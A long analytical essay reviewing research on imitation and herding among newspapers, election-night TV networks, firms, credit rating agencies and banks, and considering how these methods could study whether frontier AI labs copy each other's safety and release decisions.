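Journalists see their competitors' choices all day and publish their own with a date and sometimes a time. This has allowed media researchers since the 1950s to study how working professionals watch one another, by interviewing editors, observing newsrooms and comparing what rivals published. Copying has always been hard to identify because news organisations cover the same events and buy from the same suppliers, so much of their output would match even if they never looked at one another.

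### Why small papers followed large ones

In *Newspaper 'Opinion Leaders' and Processes of Standardization*, Breed (1955) asked why hundreds of American papers put the same stories at the top of the front page. Any editor would lead with the outbreak of a war, but papers also agreed on stories that seemed no more important than others. Breed, a former newspaperman turned sociologist, interviewed about 120 journalists for an average of well over an hour each. He concluded that larger papers influenced smaller ones, a pattern he called arterial. A weekly in rural Iowa might look to the nearest daily for guidance, the daily to the *Des Moines Register*, and the *Register* to papers in Chicago, Minneapolis and New York.

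Reporters told Breed they read about five newspapers a day, and editors about seven. No editor flatly denied checking how other papers ranked the news. Editors typically agreed that it helped, then quickly added that they didn't copy. Only one journalist described the pattern before Breed brought it up, which suggests that most were barely aware of it.

Some of the reasons Breed gives resemble those in the theory of cascades. Journalism had no tested body of knowledge about what makes one story more important than another. A small-town editor had a few rules of thumb and little time, but he knew that the *New York Times* employed experienced specialists to make the same choice, so it made sense to defer to them. Other reasons are closer to reputational herding. A journalist whose judgement was questioned could point to a bigger paper that had made the same choice. He might also hope to work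 there. Breed asked where departing staff went, and most answers were larger papers or news agencies. One associate editor could remember only two people in 31 years who had left for a smaller paper.

Breed also found a common cause of the similarity between papers. Each morning the news agencies sent their subscribers a "budget", a list of about ten stories they expected to be the day's most important. At the Associated Press (AP), one editor in New York and two assistants on the other shifts drew up the list. Every editor Breed contacted looked at the budget daily, and one said that you could almost lay out the paper from it without seeing the news. Two small papers might therefore have had matching front pages because both followed the budget, without copying each other or the *Times*.

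Breed did not measure how much of the similarity came from each source. To do so, he proposed comparing a large paper's front page with those of smaller papers nearby, watching what the smaller papers do when the large one suddenly changes its lead story, and using distant papers as controls. His evidence is mostly what editors said about themselves, and they had some reason to understate how much they copied.

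Watching a rival can also make a newsroom do the opposite of copying it. In Trenton, New Jersey, the *Trentonian* broke a story about some $700,000 of federal money for slum clearance and ran it on several front pages. The older and larger *Trenton Times* gave it a few lines. Reporters on both papers told Breed that the *Times* was playing the story down because its rival had printed it first. Some editors also distrusted particular leading papers. One said that if the Hearst papers made a lot of a story, he double-checked it for a false angle. A researcher who counts only similarities will miss these effects.

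### Agreement among reporters who saw the same thing

Breed's editors were often judging events they had not witnessed, but Timothy Crouse, a writer for *Rolling Stone*, found the same behaviour among reporters who had all watched the same events. His book *The Boys on the Bus* (1973) follows the journalists who covered the 1972 American presidential campaign, and it popularised the term "pack journalism". In one well-known scene, reporters who have just watched a debate between Hubert Humphrey and George McGovern ask Walter Mears of AP what the lead is, meaning the opening sentence that tells readers what the story is about.

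The reporters had heard the whole debate, so they didn't need Mears for the facts. But his version would reach their editors first, and a reporter who led with something else would have to explain why. Crouse's account is anecdotal, and he chose his scenes to entertain, but it describes a pressure that better information would not relieve. A reporter could be confident in his own judgement and still prefer not to defend it to his editor over the telephone.

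Wolfgang Donsbach, a German communication researcher, offers a different account in *Psychology of News Decisions* (2004). Journalists have to decide quickly what is true and what matters, often with no objective standard to check against. Donsbach argues that two psychological needs shape these decisions. Journalists need other people to confirm their perceptions, which colleagues and rival media do, and they need to protect the views they already hold.

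He builds on social psychology, including Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to move, so nobody could know the answer. People who gave estimates in a group gradually settled on a common range, and kept to it when later tested alone. If journalists behave similarly, they may sincerely believe the judgement they have absorbed from others. Asking them whether they copied, even in private, would then reveal little.

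Donsbach's account is a framework for interpreting earlier research, and it doesn't establish how often each need determines what gets published. It applies best where journalists get little feedback from events. A reporter who gets a football score wrong finds out at once, but nobody can prove that the wrong story led the front page.

### Measuring who follows whom

Pablo Boczkowski used observation and measurement to study Argentina's two leading newspapers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, and their websites in *News at Work* (2010). He and Martín de Santos had already compared the papers' content in *When More Media Equals Less News* (2007) and found that the two print editions had become more alike in their choice of hard news, such as politics and economics. This happened as the websites began publishing throughout the day.

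Boczkowski observed that newsroom staff who produced hard news watched competitors' websites, television and the news agencies almost continuously. When a rival posted a story they lacked, they soon noticed and usually covered it too. Staff who produced features watched and imitated competitors less, although they worked for the same company and had the same technology. The technology therefore made imitation easier but not inevitable.

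Many of the journalists disliked the result, and so did many readers. But a journalist who ignored a rival's story risked an immediate question from an editor, while the benefit of a more varied press would be spread across everyone. Journalists could therefore object to herding and still take part in it. The study covers two papers in one country, and timing alone doesn't prove that monitoring caused all of the increase in overlap. It is still stronger evidence than Breed's, because Boczkowski watched the imitation happen and also measured how similar the published stories were.

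Other researchers look for imitation in the timing of coverage. They call it intermedia agenda-setting when one outlet's attention to a subject increases another's. In *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Rens Vliegenthart and Stefaan Walgrave (2008) analysed how nine Belgian newspapers and television news programmes covered 25 issues from 1993 to 2000. In essence, they tested whether one outlet's coverage helped predict another's the next day, after accounting for the second outlet's own recent coverage.

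Outlets often influenced one another's coverage, but the effect depended on the circumstances and was mostly short-lived. Newspapers influenced television more than television influenced newspapers, and outlets were more likely to follow others that used the same language. Influence between outlets largely disappeared during election campaigns, when parties and scheduled events gave every newsroom the same material at the same time. Coverage can therefore be most similar during campaigns, even though outlets then have little influence on one another.

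A one-day delay suggests copying but doesn't prove it. A newspaper with better sources may learn of something first, and a television reporter may find it independently the next morning. Daily data also miss imitation that happens within minutes. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud (2020) were able to detect such fast imitation in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, which covers everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013. They used software to group articles about the same event, put them in order of publication and find passages that matched word for word. A quarter of stories appeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, and only about a third of the content was original.

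Given the speed, much of the overlap is unlikely to come from independent reporting. But one of the 86 outlets was the national news agency, AFP, and many of the others pay to reprint its articles, so some of the matching text is like Breed's wire copy. Reprinting a paragraph also differs from adopting a judgement, because an editor may copy a rival's account of a fire without caring whether the rival thought the fire important.

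More recent work suggests that newsrooms have also begun to follow social media. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, in *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media* (2020), traced French news events through nearly two billion tweets and found that a story's popularity on Twitter increased its coverage in established media. Two outlets that both respond to Twitter will converge even if they ignore each other, so a study of recent imitation has to account for the audience's visible interests as well as what rivals publish.

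### Election night 2000

None of these studies could measure how often imitation led to a mistake, because there is no correct front page to compare against. Election calls, however, can be checked against the result. On the night of 7 November 2000, the American television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida, retracted that, announced that George W. Bush had won the state and with it the presidency, and then retracted that too.

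ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox and AP jointly owned Voter News Service (VNS), which surveyed voters as they left polling stations, collected vote counts, ran statistical models on both and sent the results to all its owners at once. The arrangement saved money. The owners had not always competed to call races first. Walsh (2001) recounts in *US networks, Congress whitewash media role in 2000 election* that the pooled service's own staff made all the projections in 1990 and 1992. In 1994, ABC set up its own team and used the shared data to call several races before anyone else. The other networks responded by forming teams too. Walsh was writing for the World Socialist Web Site and is hostile to the networks, but his chronology draws heavily on CBS's 87-page review of its own conduct.

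The fullest public record is *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001), the transcript of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing at which the heads of the networks testified under oath. The times below come mainly from the transcript and from Walsh. CBS and CNN shared a decision team, and their times for the Bush call are approximate.

| Organisation | Florida for Gore | Florida for Bush |
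|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| CBS and CNN | about 7:50 p.m. | about 2:18 a.m. |
| Fox | 7:52 p.m. | 2:16 a.m. |
| VNS | 7:52 p.m. | no call |
| AP | 7:53 p.m. | no call |
| ABC | 7:55 p.m. on radio, 8:02 p.m. on television | 2:20 a.m. |

All five networks made the Bush calls within four minutes, but that timing alone does not show herding. The Gore calls were nearly as close together, at six minutes if ABC's radio announcement counts, and shared data can explain that closeness almost entirely. ABC made its Gore call later on television, but the network was in a commercial and local-programming break when its radio service made the announcement, so the delay does not show that ABC was more careful.

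### What the shared data explains

ABC, in a review its lawyers helped conduct, traced the Gore call to three faults in the VNS system. The survey of voters overstated Gore's lead. VNS underestimated the number of absentee ballots, which favoured Bush. And the model compared the results with the 1998 election for governor, when the 1996 presidential election would have been a better match. ABC said it probably would not have made the call if any one of these faults had been absent.

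VNS checked its survey against actual votes from the first polling districts to report, but those districts were unrepresentative, and the comparison wrongly suggested that the survey had understated Gore's lead. Members of the CBS and CNN team said afterwards that if they hadn't called the state at 7:50, they would certainly have called it at 8:10 on the data they had by then. If they were right, watching NBC brought their mistake forward by at most about twenty minutes.

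AP made the same error, even though it had its own network for counting votes. Its editors expected a close race and were sceptical when the survey showed Gore ahead by more than six points, so they waited. They made the call once the first real votes seemed to confirm the lead. Too few votes had been counted by then for a separate count to be much use, and AP was relying on the same survey as everyone else.

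At 2:10 a.m. nearly all the votes were in, but the shared data was still wrong. VNS estimated that 179,000 votes remained to be counted, when the real number was about 359,000, because it had assumed that the missing polling districts were the same size as the ones that had reported. A faulty storage device in Volusia County had also inflated Bush's lead by about 20,000 votes.

The two errors together made a close race look settled. To catch up, a trailing candidate needs half of the remaining votes plus half of the current lead. Gore appeared to trail by about 50,000 votes with 179,000 left to count, so he seemed to need roughly 64% of them, and the VNS screen showed 63%. In fact he trailed by about 30,000 with 359,000 left, so he needed only about 54%. Many of the uncounted ballots came from strongly Democratic areas, so he could quite possibly have won that share.

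Anyone who read the VNS screen at 2:10 could have made the Bush call without seeing a rival do it. ABC thought it had some protection against such errors because there had been a plan to feed AP's vote count into the VNS models as a check, but it learned afterwards that nobody had done this. Each owner of the shared system could assume the check was in place, and none had noticed it was missing.

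### What watching rivals explains

AP had access to the VNS data, but neither it nor VNS itself called Florida for Bush, as John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, noted. The networks could therefore have avoided the mistake, even though the data made it an easy one to make.

AP's decision not to call the race is the more informative one. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Blame TV Networks for Election 'Debacle'* attributes it to AP's independent figures, which did help. In AP's count, Bush's lead fell from over 100,000 at 1 a.m. to about 45,000 shortly after 2 a.m., then to less than 16,000 in the next fifteen minutes. But AP's count also contained the Volusia error until after the networks had made their calls. Louis Boccardi, AP's president, testified that his staff thought Gore had a slim chance even before the correction, and after allowing for the VNS estimate of the remaining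 vote. They relied on the knowledge of reporters in Miami and Washington as well as the numbers. So when AP held back, its evidence was somewhat better than the networks' but still partly wrong.

AP held off declaring a winner despite pressure from newspaper editors, who had seen the networks declare one and phoned AP's offices to demand an explanation. At 3:11 a.m., when the gap was about 6,000 votes, AP told its clients in a note that the result was still uncertain. The networks withdrew their call for Bush at around 4 a.m.

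The best evidence that rivals influenced the networks' calls comes from ABC, the last network to call the election for Bush. It had let its decision team follow competitors' coverage because it thought their projections might be useful information, which is the reasoning behind a cascade. David Westin, the president of ABC News, described something closer to reputational herding. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that when four competitors have named the next president and you haven't, "there is a lot of competitive pressure, no matter what anybody tells you". Westin had reason to blame only the faulty data, so his admission carries some weight. ABC then promised to shield the team from rivals' coverage.

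The Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls* describes similar evidence from CNN's control room. Somebody shouted that MSNBC, NBC's cable channel, had called the election. Tension rose as executives searched the Florida data, and a minute later CNN's political director announced that CNN was calling it for Bush. He was looking at data, so he wasn't copying blindly, but he had only a minute to decide whether MSNBC was wrong.

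CNN commissioned a review from two journalism academics and a political commentator, who concluded that the networks had acted on weak information because they wanted to be first, or at least not consistently behind. They compared the coverage to a "collective drag race", according to Next TV's *CNN fesses up on election "debacle"*. One of the reviewers, Joan Konner, argued in her testimony that the system combined the drawbacks of cooperation and competition. Because the networks shared a single source, one network's figures could not expose an error in another's. Separate teams then rushed to interpret that source with no additional evidence.

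The networks that followed Fox also had no way to know why it had made the call first. John Ellis, who led Fox's decision team, was Bush's cousin and spoke to him during the night. Fox's chairman, Roger Ailes, testified that all four members of the team had to agree on a call, and the committee's investigators found no evidence of intentional bias at any network. But a rival that treated Fox's call as independent evidence was mostly relying on VNS data it already had, interpreted by people whose reasoning it couldn't examine.

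Given what was on its screen, ABC might well have called Florida for Bush even if it had seen no other network do so, though nobody can establish this. But even a small influence on timing could have been decisive. Bush's lead in AP's count fell by nearly two-thirds in the quarter of an hour around the networks' announcements, so a team that waited a little longer would have had much stronger grounds for doubt. Watching rivals could therefore have caused an error without changing anybody's opinion, by making them act on it ten minutes too soon.

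### The next close election

The networks' reforms addressed different causes. ABC concentrated on insulating itself from rivals. CNN promised to pay for a second source of data in close states, and not to name a winner where the margin was below one percentage point. CBS decided to move its decision team into the election-night studio, so the analysts would hear what reporters were finding, and to put a senior manager in charge who could resist pressure when others had already made a call. Its review recommended being ready to make calls second or even last.

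In 2004 the presidency depended on Ohio. Fox called the state for Bush at 12:41 a.m. and NBC had joined it by 1 a.m., according to UPI's *Too close to call?* (2004), but ABC, CBS and CNN held back. This time the other networks did not follow within minutes, even after two rivals had made the call. UPI attributes their greater caution to their embarrassment in 2000. The networks had also replaced VNS by then, so we cannot tell how much any one reform contributed.

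Bush did win Ohio, so the networks that waited were no more accurate than the ones that didn't, and they served viewers who wanted a prompt answer less well. Deciding independently is a disadvantage when the first network to call a race is right, which is most of the time. By CBS's count, its method had produced only six wrong calls in more than 2,000 races from the 1960s until 2000. A network that followed its rivals throughout those years would rarely have been wrong, but it would have learned little about how it would cope on a night when they were wrong.

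### Applying the methods to AI labs

Researchers could use several of these methods on frontier labs. Breed's untested experiment is probably the easiest to adapt. When a leading lab changes a safety rule or releases a new kind of model, a researcher could record which other labs change their own rules or releases, how quickly, and whether companies with little reason to watch the leader do the same. Software like Cagé and colleagues' could trace wording through dated safety documents, though it would detect copied text more reliably than copied judgements.

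The statistical studies will be harder to reproduce for AI labs. Nine outlets and 25 issues over eight years provide hundreds of thousands of daily observations, while a lab makes only a handful of major releases a year. Evidence from inside the organisation therefore matters more. Boczkowski could watch journalists see a rival's story and react to it. An observer at a lab would need similar access before a competitor acted. Interviews afterwards would be a poor substitute if Donsbach is right that people sincerely adopt a shared view.

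A review after a failure could borrow the useful questions from the Florida inquiries: who had which data at what time, what each team knew about its rivals, and who looked at the same evidence and declined to act. The last question would be harder to answer for labs than for AP, because labs' delays often go unseen. AP's silence was conspicuous within minutes because everyone expected it to make a call.

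Mistakes in election calls are also found sooner than mistakes in AI release decisions, and are easier to reverse. Florida's officials kept counting votes whatever the networks said, and their count exposed each mistake in about two hours. CNN's reviewers thought the false calls had harmed both journalism and the country, but a network could withdraw its call and list the state as undecided again. A lab that misjudges a rare danger does not find out so quickly, and withdrawing the model would not undo harm already done with it.

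## Firms and risk assessors that copy their rivals

Companies copy one another even on expensive decisions, such as which country to expand into or whom to hire for a takeover, and researchers have tried to explain why. Credit rating agencies are the closest parallel to frontier labs, because they compete for business and publish judgements of risk that their rivals can read.

### Three pressures towards likeness

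*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures, other than competition, that make organisations in the same field similar. It argues that competition, which eliminates inefficient organisations and leaves those that have found the best way to work, no longer explains much of this similarity.

Coercive pressure comes from governments and anyone else an organisation depends on, such as a large customer that insists on a certain kind of accounts. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share an idea of how to do the job because they took the same courses and move between the same employers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems successful, which leads to mimetic isomorphism. One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is late nineteenth-century Japan, whose government sent officials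 to study the French courts and the British navy before it built its own.

A practice can spread under any of these pressures even if it doesn't work well. Making an organisation look respectable to regulators, recruits or customers may be enough.

DiMaggio and Powell predict more copying where organisations don't understand how their methods produce results, and where their goals are vague. Both conditions apply to release decisions at frontier labs. Nobody has established which evaluations reliably reveal catastrophic dangers, and reasonable people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Labs can easily see which rivals succeed commercially, but not which succeed at preventing rare disasters, so a lab might adopt the safety practices of whichever company has the most popular model, even if those practices had nothing to do with the model's popularity.

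DiMaggio and Powell's theory is more useful for listing the pressures that could make companies similar than for identifying which one was responsible. They accept that these pressures overlap in practice. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know more about what the companies were trying to achieve.

### Copying to learn and copying to keep up

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) reviews theories of imitation from several disciplines and divides them into two groups. In information-based theories, a company follows others because it thinks they know more. In rivalry-based theories, it follows them to avoid falling behind or to keep competition from intensifying. The information cascade belongs to the first group. The AI race experiment is closer to the second, because both players already knew the risk.

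The two motives can produce the same decision, but they should leave different evidence.

| | Copying because a rival may know more | Copying to avoid falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a company follows | Whoever seems well informed, including companies in other markets | Close competitors, whether or not they seem well informed |
| When copying increases | When the company is unsure what works | When rivals are competing for the same customers |
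| Response to evidence that the rival was wrong | The company reconsiders, even if the rival does not | The company carries on until the rival changes |
| Typical pattern over time | One decision, which may later unravel | Repeated rounds in which companies match each other's latest move |

Suppose Lab A cuts its pre-release testing from eight weeks to four, and Lab B does the same. Lab B may have inferred that Lab A had found four weeks to be enough. If so, an independent study showing that four weeks is too short should persuade Lab B to go back to eight. But if Lab B cut its testing because it was afraid of losing a month of sales, the study will make little difference unless Lab A also goes back.

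How frontier labs respond to new evidence is more revealing than whom they follow. The leading labs are probably the best-informed companies in the industry and also one another's closest competitors, so both theories predict that they will watch each other.

The distinction also affects whether copying produces a shared blind spot. Lab B has a blind spot if it trusts Lab A's judgement and so never learns what longer testing would have found. If it cuts testing to keep up, it may know it is taking a risk, but it still won't know which flaws it has missed. Rivalry can therefore create blind spots too, even when everyone understands that less testing is worse.

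### How companies chose an adviser

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, tested whether companies copy what is common (frequency imitation), what certain kinds of company do (trait imitation), or what seems to have worked (outcome imitation). They examined which investment bank the buyer hired as its adviser in 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993.

This was a good decision to study because its result was partly measurable. A buyer usually pays a premium over the target company's market price, and a low premium is generally good for the buyer. Haunschild and Miner could therefore compare the effect of a bank's popularity with the effect of the premiums its earlier clients had paid.

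They found all three kinds of imitation, each operating independently. But companies considered other buyers' results only when those results were extremely clear, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997). Buyers more often hired banks associated with low premiums, but they sometimes hired banks associated with high ones, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

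When companies were uncertain, for example about what the target company was worth, they gave more weight to how many other companies used a bank and relatively less to premiums. This supports DiMaggio and Powell's prediction. It is also worrying, because it means that companies relied more on what others did, and less on how it had turned out, when they were least sure of their own judgement.

The pattern in the study would be hard to explain if buyers cared only about measured results. But it doesn't prove that every popular bank attracted clients through imitation. Many companies may hire the same bank because it is good at something that premiums don't measure, such as completing a deal quickly.

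If labs behave similarly, they should find it easier to copy a common safety practice than an effective one. The exception would be an obvious failure. Anthropic reported breaches by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which would fit this pattern, though the timing doesn't show that the disclosure prompted the report. Rivals could also learn from a serious flaw that a lab catches before release, but they may never hear about it, so labs may learn more from one another's accidents than from the methods that prevent them.

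### Analysts who joined the crowd and then left

The choice of a bank shows whom companies copied, but not whether they regretted it. In *Fool's Gold*, Rao, Greve and Davis (2001) studied what happened after securities analysts copied one another. These analysts forecast companies' profits and advise investors on their shares. Each can follow only a limited number of companies, so covering a new one leaves less time for the others.

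Rao and colleagues tracked when analysts started and stopped covering companies listed on NASDAQ, an American stock exchange. An analyst was more likely to start covering a company if other analysts had recently done so. Analysts who followed others in this way tended to overestimate the company's profits and were more likely to drop it later. Rao and colleagues attribute this to social proof, the practice of treating other people's choices as evidence that a choice is good. They argue that when several analysts start covering a company in quick succession, it looks more promising than it is, and those who follow them are then disappointed.

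Researchers may be able to detect herding without knowing anyone's motives, by looking at who later abandons a choice. An analyst who chose a company because others did has less reason to stay when the excitement fades than one who had her own reasons. Researchers could likewise record which labs adopt a new safety test soon after several rivals do, and check whether those labs are more likely to drop it than labs that adopted it alone.

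The method has two problems when applied to labs. A lab may drop a test for a good reason, for example because every new model now gets full marks. Some decisions are also much harder to abandon than an analyst's coverage. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it is expensive, so a lab could regret having followed a rival and still leave the model on the market. A lack of withdrawals would therefore be poor evidence that labs had decided independently.

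### When a third rating agency grew

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Ratings run from AAA for the safest borrowers to D for those that have defaulted, or failed to pay. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better, which are called investment grade. Investors want accurate ratings and can read them for free, but the borrower, which wants a favourable rating, usually pays the agency for it.

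Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business, but then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation, with data from 1995 to 2006, to compare the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings where Fitch was a strong competitor with their quality where it was not.

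Ratings rose where Fitch's share was larger. In one version of the analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in its share (about 14 percentage points) raised companies' ratings by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to moving one company in five up a step, for instance from A− to A. After controlling for each company's finances and lasting characteristics, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in seventeen.

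The ratings also became less informative. They were less closely related to the interest that investors demanded on bonds, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one specification, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn considered other explanations for their result. Fitch's market share was not related to profits or to the demand for debt, which counts against the idea that it grew in industries that were doing well. Company accounts did not become worse at predicting default, as they should have if Fitch had grown where defaults were harder to predict. The researchers also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share, so that later events in an industry could not affect the measure.

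Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the relationship between Fitch's market share and corporate ratings, and found none after controlling for unobserved differences between industries that could affect both. The claim that competition raised corporate ratings is therefore disputed, and the estimated size of the effect depends on how researchers separate competition from other differences between industries.

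Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their findings don't show that Moody's or S&P copied Fitch's ratings. They favour the explanation that reputation became less valuable. Careful ratings may offend a paying customer today, but they protect an agency's future business. The agency has less to protect if a new competitor is likely to take some of that business anyway. The same could happen to a lab that turns down sales to keep a reputation for caution. Some theories predict the opposite, because customers can punish a careless company more easily when they can switch to another.

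Evidence from related markets is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P began competing with a single established agency, and other research finding that competition among share analysts had good effects. Share analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use their work pay for it indirectly. Rating agencies, by contrast, first rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before the bonds mature. Labs seem closer to rating agencies in both respects, since they profit directly from approving their own models and may wait years to learn whether they underestimated a rare danger.

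### One lenient judgement among several

How much harm a lenient competitor can do depends on how people combine the competing judgements. Before July 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings to decide whether a bond belonged in its investment-grade index. A lenient rating from one agency therefore could not qualify a bond that the other rated below investment grade. Lehman then added Fitch and began to use the middle of the three ratings. A bond could qualify if any two agencies rated it investment grade, so a favourable rating from Fitch could make up for an unfavourable one from Moody's or S&P.

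A competitor clause may give even more influence to the most lenient company. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing a comparable model with safeguards that are too weak. The chance that at least one does so is about 34%, and the chance that at least two do is about 5%. A clause that a single rival can trigger would apply more than six times as often as one that required two. OpenAI's clause is optional, so these figures describe how often OpenAI could use it.

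### Adjusting a rating to match a rival's

The best evidence that rating agencies responded to each other's judgements comes from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the right to receive their payments into slices called tranches. Investors in the senior tranches are paid first, so they lose money only if many of the loans fail. An agency could therefore give a senior tranche an AAA rating even when most of the loans in the pool were much riskier.

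Each agency used a statistical model to estimate how much of a CDO deserved an AAA rating, but could depart from the model's estimate. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared S&P's and Moody's decisions and found that the agencies adjusted AAA shares upward from their own models' estimates when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Suppose one agency's model supported an AAA rating for 70% of a deal, while its rival's assumptions supported 75%. The stricter agency would have a commercial reason to approve more than 70%, since the issuer might otherwise take its business elsewhere.

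Griffin and colleagues wanted to distinguish this behaviour, which they call rating catering, from rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the favourable ones. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with one rating should have been riskier, because the other agency may have refused to give them a AAA.

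The rating agencies' adjustments and disagreements when a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) was issued were also associated with later downgrades. This makes it less likely that the analysts had simply corrected their models with good judgement, because the securities with the largest upward adjustments should then have performed as well as the others.

This result seems to conflict with a finding in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as the shopping explanation predicts. But the studies measured different things, since Griffin and colleagues examined defaults among AAA tranches. Issuers could also shop for ratings while agencies cater to them. More than 80% of the tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data had ratings from two or three agencies, which limits how much shopping can explain.

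Catering is a form of herding, since an agency might not have gone beyond its own model without its rival's example. But the agency could have followed its rival without believing that the rival knew better. Lieberman and Asaba's rivalry-based explanation fits at least as well as their information-based one, and better information about the underlying loans might not have stopped the catering.

### The error that more than one agency could make alone

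Catering can't explain everything that went wrong with CDO ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz offer anecdotal evidence that one of the main causes was relying too heavily on statistical models that did not account for how a weak economy causes many borrowers to default together.

Suppose a pool contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money if four or more default. If the defaults are independent, this happens about 1.3% of the time. Now suppose that one year in five is a recession, and that each loan's chance of default is 30% in a recession and 5% in other years. The average is still 10%, so an analyst who checked each loan separately would find nothing wrong. But the senior tranche now loses money about 7.1% of the time, more than five times as often.

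Agencies that each made this mistake would have agreed with one another without copying. None of them would have noticed it, whereas an agency that raised a rating above its model's output had at least some warning that it was being generous. Forbidding agencies to look at each other's ratings would have addressed the catering but not the faulty assumption.

Labs could make a similar mistake if they judge models one at a time. Each might conclude that its own model adds only a small risk, while none considers what would happen if the same weakness affected all the models at once. Comparing the labs' conclusions would not reveal the problem, because each could be correct about its own model.

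### What later defaults make it possible to check

Researchers could establish these things about rating agencies largely because default is a clear outcome. Becker and Milbourn had 18,651 observations of whether a company defaulted within three years. About 1% were defaults, which gave them roughly 190 to compare with earlier ratings. The agencies also used closely matching scales, so an A− from S&P was comparable to an A− from Fitch. Bond prices provided another continuous measure of risk, set by investors who would lose money if they were wrong.

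For the dangers that matter most, AI release decisions have no equivalent of the later default. Suppose labs had made fifty comparable releases without a catastrophe. Even if the true risk were about 6% per release, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of that record. It would therefore do little to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, and it would not show which lab had judged the risk best.

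Even a clean record over a longer period would be ambiguous. A model may cause no harm because it was never dangerous, because its safeguards worked, or because nobody capable of misusing it tried. A lab also changes the outcome it is trying to predict whenever it adds a filter or restricts access, whereas a rating agency does not usually control whether the borrower repays. Labs use different tests and thresholds, so two findings of "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing.

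Researchers could look for catering without waiting for a catastrophe, however. Griffin and colleagues found adjustments by comparing what an agency's model supported with what the agency decided. Labs have similar records, such as the advice that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives the company's leaders. With access to enough of these records, an investigator could check whether leaders overrule cautious advice more often after a rival's release. Major releases are rare, so the answer would remain uncertain for a long time. The comparison could show whether a decision departed from the lab's own evidence, but only later harm could fully test whether the advice was right.

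### Banks that prefer to fail together

Rating agencies had a reason to match a rival's leniency before anyone knew how the investment would turn out. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), a theoretical paper about how governments deal with failed banks, argues that banks may also have a reason to prefer failing together to failing alone.

If one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, often cheaply, and its owners lose their investment. If many fail at once, there may not be enough healthy buyers, and the government may find that a rescue does less damage than letting them all close. Banks can foresee this, and lending to the same industries as their competitors makes them more likely to fail together and be worth rescuing.

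Suppose there are two banks and two industries, and each industry independently has a 10% chance of collapse. Each bank lends to one industry and fails if that industry collapses. Both banks fail 1% of the time if they choose different industries and 10% of the time if they choose the same one. Each bank's own chance of failure is 10% in either case, so a supervisor who examined the banks separately would see no difference. The difference matters a lot to the owners, because a bank that lends to the same industry as its rival never fails alone, and a rescue is likely when both fail.

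A bank that copies its rival also loses the chance to buy that rival cheaply if the rival fails alone. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks weigh this loss against the value of a rescue. The incentive to herd is stronger for small banks, which the government would not rescue if they failed alone. A government could remove the incentive by promising never to rescue any bank, but banks won't believe the promise if breaking it would be the sensible choice in a crisis.

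The argument applies only partly to labs. A failed bank needs money to survive, but a lab whose model harms other people may remain solvent, so the equivalent of a rescue would be leniency. If one lab's model had a dangerous flaw, a government could order its withdrawal and customers could switch to another model. If every leading model had the same flaw, withdrawing them all would disrupt everyone who relied on them, so a government might let them stay in use while the labs looked for a fix. Labs might also expect courts and the public to be more forgiving of a mistake the whole industry had made.

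Following common practice can help a defendant show that it took reasonable care, but it doesn't guarantee that a court will agree. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat owner argued that few comparable tugs carried radios that could have warned the crew of a storm. The court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

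Failing together could also be worse for labs than failing alone. A government might blame an isolated accident on one careless company but respond to a failure across the industry with strict rules for everyone, as nuclear operators feared after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A lab that expected this would have a reason to avoid taking the same risks as its competitors and to warn them about flaws. Which incentive is stronger depends on how governments would react, and no AI disaster has been large enough to show that.

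There is no direct evidence that a lab has taken on a risk because its rivals shared it. The closest example in the labs' published rules is Anthropic's provision for marginal risk, which makes a release easier to justify as more companies offer models with the same dangers. As in the banks' reasoning, each company's position improves when others take the same risk, but the provision doesn't depend on anyone expecting a rescue.

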